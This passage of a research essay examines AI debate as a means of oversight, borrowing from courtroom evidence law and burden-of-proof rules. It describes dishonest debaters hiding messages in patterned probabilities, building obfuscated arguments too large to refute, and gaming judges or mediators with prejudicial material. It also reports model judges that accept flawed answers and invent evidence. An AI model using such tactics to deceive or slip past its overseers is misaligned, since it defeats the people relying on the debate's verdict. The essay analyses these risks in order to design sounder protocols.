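The bridge example is more worrying, although the theorem does not cover it. A debater writing in ordinary language chooses which facts to mention, their order and the wording, which gives it far more freedom than leeway of a fraction of a percentage point.

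Their proposed defence gives debater B a second kind of challenge. B can claim that A's probabilities have been biased in one direction over the last W steps, even if each was acceptable on its own. The judge collects human judgments on all W steps, subtracts the resulting shares from A's probabilities, and averages the differences. Honest errors fall on both sides and mostly cancel, while a constant bias remains. B wins if the average difference is at least 1/(4d√W), so checking more steps makes a smaller bias detectable. For a bias of 1/(d√W) or more, Holland and colleagues proved that the biased debater wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time.

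This makes the judge's work even less practical. With K = 1, the theorem guarantees that B can catch a bias of 1/2,400 only if the window covers at least 256 steps. A single challenge would then take about 11 billion human judgments.

The check also catches only bias in a consistent direction. A debater could shift its probabilities up and down in a fixed pattern that averages to zero, and someone who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers the strategy they studied and does not rule out hidden information in a transcript.

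### No direct test with language models

Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which language models questioned saved copies of each other during a debate. Recent experiments have used simpler formats. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask it whether a statement is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate.

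Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns and let the judge ask questions only in consultancy. Liu and colleagues' debates had no stage for questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question either debater during the debate, but the debater who answered had seen everything said so far, so it could still choose whichever meaning had become convenient.

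*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) is the closest recent work, though it does not study debate. It argues that asking an AI assistant about its own actions is unreliable because developers generally don't train models to report their own misbehaviour. The researchers trained a second role within the same model, an observer that answers questions about the assistant and is rewarded when its answers match what the assistant did. They scored each method on how well it ranked bad behaviour above acceptable behaviour, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five tests not used in training, the observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.864 for training for honesty and 0.828 for having another model monitor the transcript.

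The result suggests that a model can learn to give accurate answers about itself. But the observer's only goal was accuracy, whereas a debater's copy has learned to help its side win, so it might become very good at giving consistent but false answers. Recchia and colleagues similarly argue that strategies people use to question current AI systems may fail on later ones that can keep a long story consistent or deliberately hide their errors. Cross-examination would then depend entirely on the opponent to find the false part and on the judge to recognise it.

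Researchers could test without much difficulty whether questioning saved copies of a debater helps judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can create a copy by removing messages from what the model sees. To recreate the physics rule, the developer would keep everything up to the disputed statement, including any private notes the debater had made by then, and delete the rest. Researchers could then hold the same debates without questions, with questions in the open debate, and with questions to saved copies. Comparing the last two would show whether questioning copies helps judges more than questioning in the open debate does.

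## Does keeping prejudicial material from the judge improve verdicts?

Excluding misleading material can improve verdicts if the fact-finder would otherwise give weak evidence far too much weight, but it always discards some true information. Cross-examination can only weaken such material after the fact-finder has heard it. Telling people or language models to ignore what they already know is less reliable than exclusion.

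### What Rule 403 weighs

Rule 403 lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence only if its potential harm *substantially* outweighs its value as proof, so the jury hears the evidence in a close case.

Evidence can damage one side without being unfairly prejudicial. A clear video of the defendant robbing a shop is damaging because it is good proof. A gruesome photograph of a victim may be unfair if it makes jurors want to punish somebody but doesn't help them work out who is guilty.

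Two narrower rules cover evidence that jurors are likely to overvalue. The rule on character evidence stops a lawyer from arguing that a defendant who stole before probably stole this time. A past theft may well make another more likely, but jurors can overestimate how much, or worry less about convicting someone who has done wrong before. Police may also look first at people with criminal records, in which case a record may explain why the defendant became a suspect but be weak evidence of guilt.

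The hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. Suppose a witness testifies that a neighbour told her the defendant ran from the house. The neighbour may have lied or seen someone else, and the defence can't question the neighbour about it. Jurors might still treat the report like eyewitness testimony. The strength of this reason for the rule depends on how well cross-examination exposes unreliable testimony, and in Lebensfeld and Smalarz's experiment it did not help evaluators tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

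A general ban on hearsay would work badly in AI debate, because debaters constantly report what studies, documents and other people say, and the judge can rarely question the source. Verifying quotations at least confirms that the source contains the quoted words.

### Why leaving out true information can help

Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 50% likely, or odds of 1 to 1. The judge then sees another piece of evidence, which is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. This should double the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. But the judge finds the evidence so striking that they raise the odds tenfold, to 10 to 1, or 91%.

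If the judge never sees the item, the judge's belief stays at 50%, which is 17 percentage points below the correct 67%. Seeing the item raises it to 91%, which is 24 points too high. Exclusion therefore leaves the judge closer to the correct belief, even though the item was true and relevant. In a criminal trial, a jury that convicts at 90% certainty would convict on this evidence, although a third of the defendants in such cases would be innocent.

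In a debate where the judge picks the more likely answer, the effect on the verdict depends on the other evidence. In this table, the claim wins if the judge's belief in it is above 50%, and a verdict is wrong if the full evidence does not support it.

| Belief without the item | Correct belief with it | Judge's belief with it | Effect of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | None, because the claim loses anyway |
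| 20% | 33% | 71% | Prevents a wrong verdict |
| 40% | 57% | 87% | Causes a wrong verdict |
| 60% | 75% | 94% | None, because the claim wins anyway |

Exclusion helps if the other evidence leaves belief between about 9% and 33%, and hurts if it leaves belief between 33% and 50%.

Whether to exclude evidence depends as much on its value as on how far the judge exaggerates it. Suppose a DNA match should multiply the odds by 20, but the judge exaggerates its effect fivefold and multiplies them by 100. Starting from 50%, the judge's belief rises to 99% when it should be 95%. Excluding the match would leave it at 50%, which is much further from 95%. Rule 403 reflects this by having trial judges weigh the harm against the value of the proof, though they have to guess at both.

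### Can people disregard what they have heard?

If a witness blurts out that the defendant has been to prison, it is too late to exclude the information, but the judge can instruct the jury to disregard it. If the jury may use the information for one purpose but not another, the judge gives a limiting instruction instead. American courts presume that juries obey both kinds of instruction, but as Sklansky explains in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), few lawyers or scholars believe they do. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court called the idea that such instructions cure prejudice "unmitigated fiction".

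An early experiment seemed to prove him right. In the 1950s, the University of Chicago jury project gave mock jurors a case about a car accident. They awarded an average of $33,000 when there was no evidence that the defendant had insurance, $37,000 when somebody mentioned insurance, and $46,000 when somebody mentioned it and the judge told them to disregard it.

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes two common explanations for jurors' failure to disregard such evidence. Trying not to think about something can make it more prominent, especially for someone already working hard to follow a trial. People may also resist an order that limits their freedom to decide.

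Later research found a smaller problem. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. The remaining effect was small but consistent, according to passages quoted in *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, an article for trial lawyers. Evidence also had more influence when one side objected to it and the trial judge allowed it.

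Sklansky reviewed 33 studies of mock jurors and thinks the studies make instructions look less effective than they are. Some compared jurors who heard both the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither, but had no group that heard the evidence alone. They could therefore show whether an instruction works perfectly, but not whether it works at all. Most studies also asked jurors for individual verdicts without letting them deliberate, which seems to help jurors follow instructions.

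Some of the instructions were also poor. In one study, mock jurors learned that a man accused of robbing a bank had a previous conviction. The instruction limited its use to helping identify the robber, which still allowed jurors to infer from his record that he had probably robbed the bank.

In a British experiment from 1973, mock jurors convicted more often if they knew the defendant had an earlier conviction for a similar offence, but an instruction to disregard that conviction removed the difference.

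Sklansky and Steblay's group disagree less than they seem to, because an instruction can reduce the influence of evidence without removing it. That may be good enough for a court but not for debate training, because a debater learns from whatever influence is left. If an instruction halved the 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured when they added rhetoric to debates, a debater using the rhetoric would still win about four more debates in every hundred, and training would still reinforce the rhetoric.

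### Does it help to give a reason?

Jurors seem more willing to ignore evidence when the reason given is that it may be false. In a 1997 experiment, Kassin and Sommers gave mock jurors an incriminating wiretap recording that the trial judge had ruled inadmissible. Jurors who were told that the police had obtained the recording illegally convicted more often than those who were told it was unreliable. This makes sense if they were trying to reach the right verdict, since an illegal recording can still be accurate. Steblay and colleagues also found that instructions to ignore prosecution evidence worked less well when they gave no reason or said only that the evidence was obtained illegally.

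However, explaining why evidence is inadmissible can backfire. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors ignored a previous conviction when the trial judge simply ruled it out, but not when the judge explained the legal basis for the ruling. With hearsay, the explanation made no difference.

Sandberg and colleagues tested four remedies in an invented murder case. A man had shot someone in a bar fight and said it was self-defence, and the prosecution mentioned an old conviction that the law did not allow it to use. The remedies were:

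- asking jurors at the start to commit to ignoring inadmissible evidence;
- asking jurors to advise future jurors on how to ignore it;
- having the trial judge explain that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones;
- having the defence lawyer suggest that the prosecution raised the conviction because its case was weak.

The first study tried all sixteen combinations of the four remedies on 322 people. Of the fifteen effects tested, only the combined effect of all four remedies was statistically significant. With fifteen tests, at least one would look significant by luck slightly more than half the time.

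A second study, with 624 people, compared the full package with three other conditions.

| What jurors heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the old conviction | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and all four remedies | 37.2% |

The difference between the last two groups was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in the predicted direction alone. The conviction itself had also made almost no difference to the verdicts, so there was little prejudice to remove. The jurors who received the package convicted less often than those who never heard about the conviction, possibly because the defence lawyer's remark about a weak case persuaded some of them to acquit.

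### Trial judges have the same difficulty

A trial judge who decides a case without a jury must often look at evidence before ruling it inadmissible. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether judges can then disregard it. They gave written cases to 265 sitting American judges and randomly varied whether a case included inadmissible information.

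In one case, the judges set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm in a road accident. Some learned how much he had demanded in failed settlement talks, along with a reminder that the law barred them from using those talks as evidence. A demand of $175,000 lowered the average award from about $1.4 million to $612,000. In a separate comparison, a demand of $10 million raised the average from $808,000 to $2.2 million.

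Another case concerned a film consultant who said a studio had promised him a producer credit. Some judges heard a recording in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of those who ruled that the recording was confidential and therefore inadmissible, 29% found for him, compared with 56% of the judges who had not heard it.

The same thing happened in a sexual assault case. Of the judges who had no information about the woman's sexual history, 49% convicted the defendant, compared with 20% of those who read about it and ruled it inadmissible. But judges managed to ignore a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had been justified in searching.

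The inadmissible information did not always make the judges less accurate. The consultant's admission was excellent evidence that he should lose, so judges who couldn't forget it were probably more likely to be right. The law protects conversations between clients and their lawyers so that clients can speak freely, even though this leads to some wrong verdicts. The sexual history is a better example of the danger for AI debate, because it may have influenced judges more through stereotypes than through anything it proved.

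These were short written cases with no real consequences, and a full trial would give judges much more to think about. But the results are a warning for debate protocols in which the same judge decides what to ignore and picks the winner. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that judges who have seen such material consider handing the case to someone else.

### Can AI judges disregard what they have read?

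*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models released by 2025. The models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some prompts, a note described the text as a revision and gave its supposed earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random, always below the pass mark of 4.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for a large Llama model to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this drop might be reasonable, since a credible note is grounds for a lower score. It matters more how the models score the text when they are told to ignore the note.

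The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 on a single text. Without a warning, the note lowered the average score from 4.25 to 3.82. When they warned the model to disregard earlier scores and judge only by the scoring criteria, the note lowered the average slightly more, from 4.50 to 4.04. The warning did stop the model from giving lower scores when the earlier score was lower, but including the note at all still lowered its scores. Asking the model to reason through each criterion increased the drop to 0.63 points.

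The same warning worked better on another task, in which GPT-4.1 checked whether commercial messages followed the rules. The researchers gave the model a wrong label for 219 of these messages, presented as the result of an earlier check. The label reduced accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning, but accuracy with the warning was 74% whether or not the label was there. Even so, the warned model switched to the wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages it had classified correctly without the label. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that leaving out irrelevant scores is the direct safeguard, and that developers need to test any warning on the particular model and task.

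A warning may work better if it tells the judge why the material is unreliable. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to catch answers that cited outdated internet standards. The judges could read summaries of the old standard and its replacement. In some cases they also saw an official-looking record. The researchers had removed 24 replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed those old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the summaries alone, but only 1 when it also saw the record.

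In one version the researchers warned the judges that the record was incomplete, and in another they labelled it an unverified note. With either change, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught most of the errors they had missed because of the record, although Claude's improvement could have been chance. Gemma 4, a smaller model, caught at most 5 of the 13 errors it had missed for the same reason. The three larger models also wrongly rejected some standards that were still in force, as they had done without the record.

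That is roughly what an instruction to disregard should achieve, since the judge behaves as if it had never seen the material and still makes its usual mistakes. The parallel with Kassin and Sommers is encouraging, but these judges also had something to check the record against, which a debate judge without the source text may not have.

### Emotional statements and model jurors

Rules made for human jurors may also exclude the wrong material when the judge is a model. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases. Twenty language models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and decided each case with and without a statement from the defendant. In these statements, defendants expressed remorse, asked for sympathy or justified their actions.

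The statements left 70% to 80% of verdicts unchanged in most models, but they made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, Gemini 3 Flash became 0.55 points more lenient, while Qwen3 became 0.59 points harsher. A debater trained against Gemini 3 Flash might therefore learn to plead for sympathy, while one trained against Qwen3 might learn not to.

However, the statements contained more than emotion. In one example, a woman accused of stabbing her partner says he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. This is a defence, but it also admits that she stabbed him, which could justify a harsher verdict. Wu told the models to consider the statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could have ignored them.

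### Instructing the judge

The easiest way to apply courtroom exclusion rules to AI debate is to give the judge a list of things to ignore, such as appeals to pity or attacks on the other debater's motives. The developer writes the list, and the judge decides whether a passage falls under it.

This gives debaters little reason to leave out forbidden material. A debater who includes it loses only the space it takes up if the judge ignores it, and gains if it still influences the judge. A debater can also claim that its opponent's best evidence is forbidden. In a debate about whether a surgeon's method is safe, a high death rate is upsetting but important, and a dishonest debater could call it an appeal to emotion.

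Researchers have tested instructions on model judges that score texts or check citations, with the mixed results above. No published experiment seems to measure whether such a list helps the judge of an AI debate. The evidence from people isn't promising, since participants in Liu and colleagues' study who knew about a type of manipulation were no better at resisting it.

### Filtering the transcript

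Keeping prejudicial material from the judge entirely requires a mediator, either a person or a model, to read the debate before the judge does. The mediator could delete the material or rewrite it in neutral language. Rewriting is safer if the problem is the wording, because deletion would also remove facts. For example, a mediator could replace forensic jargon with plain English and keep every fact.

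The mediator then decides what counts as prejudicial, which gives it a lot of power. If it already favors one side, it may classify that side's rhetoric as fair and the other side's as misleading, and effectively decide the debate before the judge reads it. Hiding which answer each debater supports would help a little, but the arguments usually reveal which one it is.

Debaters could learn which tricks the mediator misses, and they could also misuse any right to object to each other's passages. A dishonest debater may object to true evidence in the hope that the mediator will remove it. The judge should not see these objections, because Steblay and colleagues' results suggest that a failed objection could make the disputed passage more influential.

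A developer can quantify the Rule 403 test, which a court can't do. Suppose debaters argue about many questions with known answers, and a certain kind of passage supports the right answer twice as often as the wrong one. Reading such a passage should double the judge's odds on the answer it supports. The developer can show the same debate to two fresh copies of the judge, one with the passage and one without, and compare their beliefs. If the passage multiplies the odds by ten, the mediator has a good reason to remove or rewrite it.

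The first of these numbers would change during training. Once debaters learn that a kind of passage wins debates, they will use it for wrong answers too, until it is no longer evidence that an answer is right. The developer would have to keep measuring the number on questions with known answers, which may differ from the questions that debate is meant to settle.

Kapetanovic and colleagues' comparison shows why withholding material matters, because judges that never saw the earlier scores could not be swayed by them. But the researchers knew in advance that the scores were irrelevant. A mediator in a real debate has to work out which material is irrelevant, and no published study appears to have tested such a mediator.

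### Penalising debaters in training

A developer could instead train a debater not to use prejudicial material by reducing its reward whenever it does. Whoever reviews the transcripts, whether a person or a model trained to detect such material, would then decide what counts as prejudicial.

The size of the penalty depends on how often the reviewer catches the trick. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose the trick raises the chance of winning by g. If the reviewer catches it with probability d and imposes a penalty c, the debater stops gaining from the trick once

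c > g / d

With Liu and colleagues' 8.6-point shift, g is 0.086. If a reviewer catches a fifth of cases, the penalty must be at least 0.43, almost half the value of a win.

Honest debaters pay as well, because the reviewer will sometimes mistake a fair argument for a prejudicial one. If this happens with probability f, the smallest penalty that works costs an honest debater an average of

g × f / d

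When f is 5% and d is 20%, honest debaters lose an average of about 0.02 per debate. But dishonest debaters will look for versions of the trick that the reviewer misses. If d falls to 2%, the penalty has to rise to 4.3, and honest debaters then lose an average of 0.2 per debate. They may then avoid true evidence that only resembles the trick, such as the surgeon's death rate.

The formula also suggests that penalties could be made more practical by reviewing only some debates, because honest debaters' average loss depends only on the ratio of f to d. A few experts could spend hours on 2% of the transcripts and impose large penalties, which would do less harm to honest debaters than a quick, careless check of every transcript. However, large, rare penalties would make training less stable, and reviewers can't penalise tricks they don't recognise.

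Kenton and colleagues' length limit shows that developers can restrict debaters during training, but penalties for prejudicial content still seem to be untested.

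## Who should have to prove what, and how surely?

A court has to decide a case even though the fact-finder may still be unsure after hearing all the evidence. Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that rules on the burden of proof settle such cases by fixing which side suffers when a fact remains unproven. An AI debate needs a similar rule for when the judge can't tell who is right, and every protocol has one, even if its designers didn't choose it deliberately.

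### Burdens and standards in court

The burden of production comes first. If a side offers too little evidence for any reasonable jury to find in its favour, an American trial judge can decide the issue without sending it to the jury. The burden of persuasion matters at the end, if the jurors have heard all the evidence and remain unconvinced.

The two burdens on an issue can fall on different sides. In most American states, a defendant who claims self-defence must offer some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then prove that the defendant did not act in self-defence. Courts may also consider how hard it is to prove a negative, as Linna and Linna note. This matters in debate because a critic can prove that an argument is flawed by pointing to the flaw, while a proposer would have to go through the whole argument to prove that it has none.

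American law has three main standards of proof. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital, require "clear and convincing" evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that courts generally refuse to express as a percentage.

### How sure is sure enough?

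The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a claim is true with probability p. Accepting it when it is false costs A, and rejecting it when it is true costs R. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when

p > A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrong acceptance is nine times as bad, it is 90%.

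As with proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a judge considers 300 claims 95% likely to be true, 200 claims 70% likely, 200 claims 30% likely and 300 claims 5% likely, and these probabilities are accurate.

| Standard | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Total errors | Total cost at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 150 | 750 |
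| 90% | 15 | 215 | 230 | 350 |

Raising the standard to 90% adds 80 errors but cuts the total cost by more than half. When the judge's probabilities are accurate, no standard produces fewer errors than a 50% standard. When the judge is overconfident, a higher standard may also reduce the number of errors, because some claims the judge considers 70% likely are less than 50% likely. Linna and Linna point out that language models are often overconfident.

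Fact-finders also have to understand the standard. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), in *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof*, gave mock jurors in civil cases either the usual legal wording or a percentage (51%, 71% or 91%). Jurors found for the claimant less often as the percentage rose, but the legal definitions did not have this effect. A developer can give an AI judge a percentage too, but it helps only if the judge's confidence reflects how often it is right.

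### Put the burden on the side that knows more

Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) models what a judge can learn from silence when the parties can hide evidence but not forge it. Shin concluded that the better-informed side should bear the burden of proof, and so lose when neither side produces evidence, because its silence is more revealing.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are each right in 50 of 100 disputes. Alice can prove it in 80% of the disputes where she is right, but Bob can in only 40% of his. Alice then produces proof in 40 disputes and Bob in 20, which leaves 40 disputes without proof. Alice is right in 10 of those and Bob in 30. A judge who rules against Alice whenever nobody has proof therefore makes 10 mistakes, while one who rules against Bob makes 30.

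In Shin's model, this lets an arbitrator who only listens to the parties do better than one who investigates and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. But the arbitrator has to know which party is better informed and draw the right conclusion from a party's silence. The referees in Block and Parker's experiment tended to split the money instead.

In most debates between a proposer and a critic, the proposer knows more about how it reached its answer. By Shin's reasoning, the proposer should therefore bear the burden of proof, unless the critic has the same documents and enough time to study them.

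### The standard also changes what people do

The threshold formula treats the claims as given. Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, objected in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the standard also affects how people behave before anyone goes to court. A low standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones that might look harmful at trial. He argued that the best standard depends on these effects and need not match any particular probability that the defendant is liable.

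This objection is especially relevant to debate training, because the verdicts shape the next answers. Suppose the proposer can work out the right answer or save effort by offering a plausible wrong one. Its reason to do the work is the difference between the two answers' chances of being accepted. With some invented figures:

| Standard | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gain from being right |
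|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Medium | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Very high | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

The very high standard of proof lets through the fewest wrong answers, but it gives the proposer the least reason to find a right one. Training under it could favour answers that are easy to prove over answers that are useful.

### An argument too big to refute

The rules that Barnes and colleagues developed for OpenAI's physics debates put the burden on the opponent, so an argument stands unless the opponent can point to a flaw. After each argument, the opponent can raise objections, and the first debater either concedes or challenges each one. A challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. If the debate ends early because nobody disputes the remaining objections, the judge must assume there are no other obvious ones.

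This rule makes sense if the opponent would have found any serious flaw. A debater can exploit it with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw no one can find because the argument is too large.

Suppose the dispute is whether a number several hundred digits long is prime. The number is in fact the product of two large primes. There are fast tests that show a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows the claim is false. The exchange could go like this:

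1. The dishonest debater divides all the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.
2. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but finding it could take far more computing power than either debater has.
3. The honest debater has to object to one range and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one.
4. If it picks a wrong one, the debate moves to a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins.
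5. If it happens to pick the right one, the dishonest debater divides that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and the honest debater has to guess again.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the factor is either. In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the result of the fast test. But an expert who can tell that a long argument in physics or economics reaches a wrong conclusion often has no separate proof like this.

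Moving the whole burden of proof to the proposer doesn't solve the problem. If the proposer had to prove all 1,000 steps to the judge, honest debaters could no longer win with long arguments, which are the reason for having debates. The judge cannot tell a sound argument from a flawed one by looking at them, since both may consist of 1,000 steps that each seem almost certainly right.

### Estimating in place of refuting

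*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes what each side has to do. The proposer, called the prover, no longer wins just because its opponent can't find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. In outline:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
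3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way, until it reaches something the judge can check.

Suppose the prover's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. The estimator suspects a flaw but can't find it, so it gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To save it, the prover has to show that some of the estimates are too low, but if the prover can't find the flaw either, it can't tell which ones.

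The estimator can't just give every step a low probability, because the prover would pick a clearly true step and show the estimate was wrong. The honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, whereas under the earlier rules it might have needed vastly more.

The guarantee depends on a stability condition. For a true claim, the prover must have an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The 1,000-step argument fails this condition even if every step is correct, since lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. Doubly-efficient debate has a similar weakness, measured by K. An honest prover needs a more stable argument, such as one with several independent lines of evidence, so that a small doubt about any of them barely affects the conclusion.

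So the prover has to show that its conclusion holds despite small doubts about every part of its argument, not just that nobody has found a mistake. That standard seems reasonable for a claim that a medicine works, which many separate trials may support. It is much harder to meet for a claim that a million-line program is secure, because one faulty line can make the claim false. An honest prover could therefore lose even when such a claim is true.

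### Most judging errors are wrong acceptances

Elasky and colleagues also recorded which mistakes their AI judges made on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The critic won by being right about the solution, so it had no reason to attack a good one.

They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much the critic improved this score compared with consultancy, and the two kinds of error as shares of all answers judged.

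| Debater and judge | Change in score, in points | Wrongly accepted: consultancy → debate | Wrongly rejected: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
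| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Elasky and colleagues tested each pairing in four formats, including some with no speeches after the opening. In 14 of the 20 combinations, wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors. The researchers consider wrong acceptances more harmful in training because they reward flawed reasoning, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

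The problem looks smaller than it is because the proposers were usually right. The larger Qwen model got about 26% of its programming answers wrong. In consultancy, its judge accepted roughly 61% of those wrong answers and 95% of the right ones, a gap of about 35 points. Adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 33% without making the judge reject more right ones, so the gap grew to about 62 points. A critic can therefore reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which a change of standard alone cannot do.

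The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The two unsuccessful pairings met neither condition. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the judges' explanations and found that the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% after a debate, where it apparently summarised the critic's opinion instead. No human checked these reviews, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

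Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. In the three successful pairings, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Having two consultants instead of one didn't match the critic's effect. The critic helped less when the judge was better. Its advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the larger Qwen model also served as judge.

### What would a higher standard do?

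On the programming problems, the burden of proof was already on whoever thought the solution was wrong. To reject a solution, the judge's instructions required a specific input on which the program would fail and a step-by-step trace of the failure. To accept one, the judge only had to check it on one non-trivial example, and when in doubt, it was supposed to lean towards accepting. This may be one reason the judge so often accepted wrong solutions.

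Elasky and colleagues also tried simpler instructions, but these left out three other passages along with the burden of proof, so the effect of the burden alone is unknown. With the simpler instructions, the smaller Qwen judge's score rose by about 8 points in consultancy and hardly changed in debate. The gpt-oss judge did worse in debate, partly because it produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

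The demand for proof also led some judges to make up the failing input. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen judge overruled them because of a bug that the line before it prevented. A burden of production is of little use if the judge can invent the evidence. For programs, a developer could require the critic to supply the input and then run the code on it, though someone would still have to know the right output.

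A higher standard for accepting answers could be worthwhile even if it made the judge wrongly reject many more answers. With the larger Qwen model and a critic, the judge wrongly accepted 8.7 answers out of every 100. If a higher standard halved that number and the two errors were equally bad, it would justify up to 4 additional wrong rejections per 100 answers. If a wrong acceptance were nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, it would justify up to 39. But rejecting another 39 of the roughly 74 right answers would also remove much of the proposer's incentive to find them.

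Raising the standard of proof works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. In one programming debate, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied, incorrectly, that the program treated zero as a special case. It accepted the solution with 99% confidence, so a 90% or 95% standard would not have changed the verdict.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured this problem in model judges that check factual claims against evidence. A panel of three models could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. The panel picked a side on 28 of 150 claims that the dataset labelled "conflicting". Its average confidence in those verdicts was 90%, compared with 93% when it correctly picked a side on other claims. Accepting only verdicts with at least 90% confidence would have stopped 12 of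 the 28 mistakes, but also 13 of 78 correct verdicts. That threshold makes the results slightly worse overall if accepting a wrong verdict is as bad as rejecting a correct one, but better if accepting a wrong verdict is nine times as bad.

### Will a model judge say "not proven"?

A burden of proof takes effect only if the judge notices when the evidence falls short. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect missing evidence in claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado. Working with the state's labour department, they wrote 250 questions and left one to four essential facts out of 56% of them, so that the right response to those was to ask for more information. Each model could consult the relevant law and the department's guidance.

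GPT 5.2 withheld a decision in 30% of the incomplete cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 8%. The average for four systems was 15%. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a fact that disqualified the applicant. In effect, it placed the burden of proof on the applicant and treated missing information as a failure to meet it.

The first prompt may have encouraged this, because it called for a clear determination and did not mention that the model could withhold one. Afane and colleagues then told the models to answer "inconclusive" when a critical fact was missing. GPT 5.2 began to withhold decisions even in cases with all the necessary facts.

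| Set-up | Correct when the facts were complete | Decision withheld when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, first prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, told to withhold | 68% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.5, first prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, told to withhold | 90% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist | 89% | 89% |

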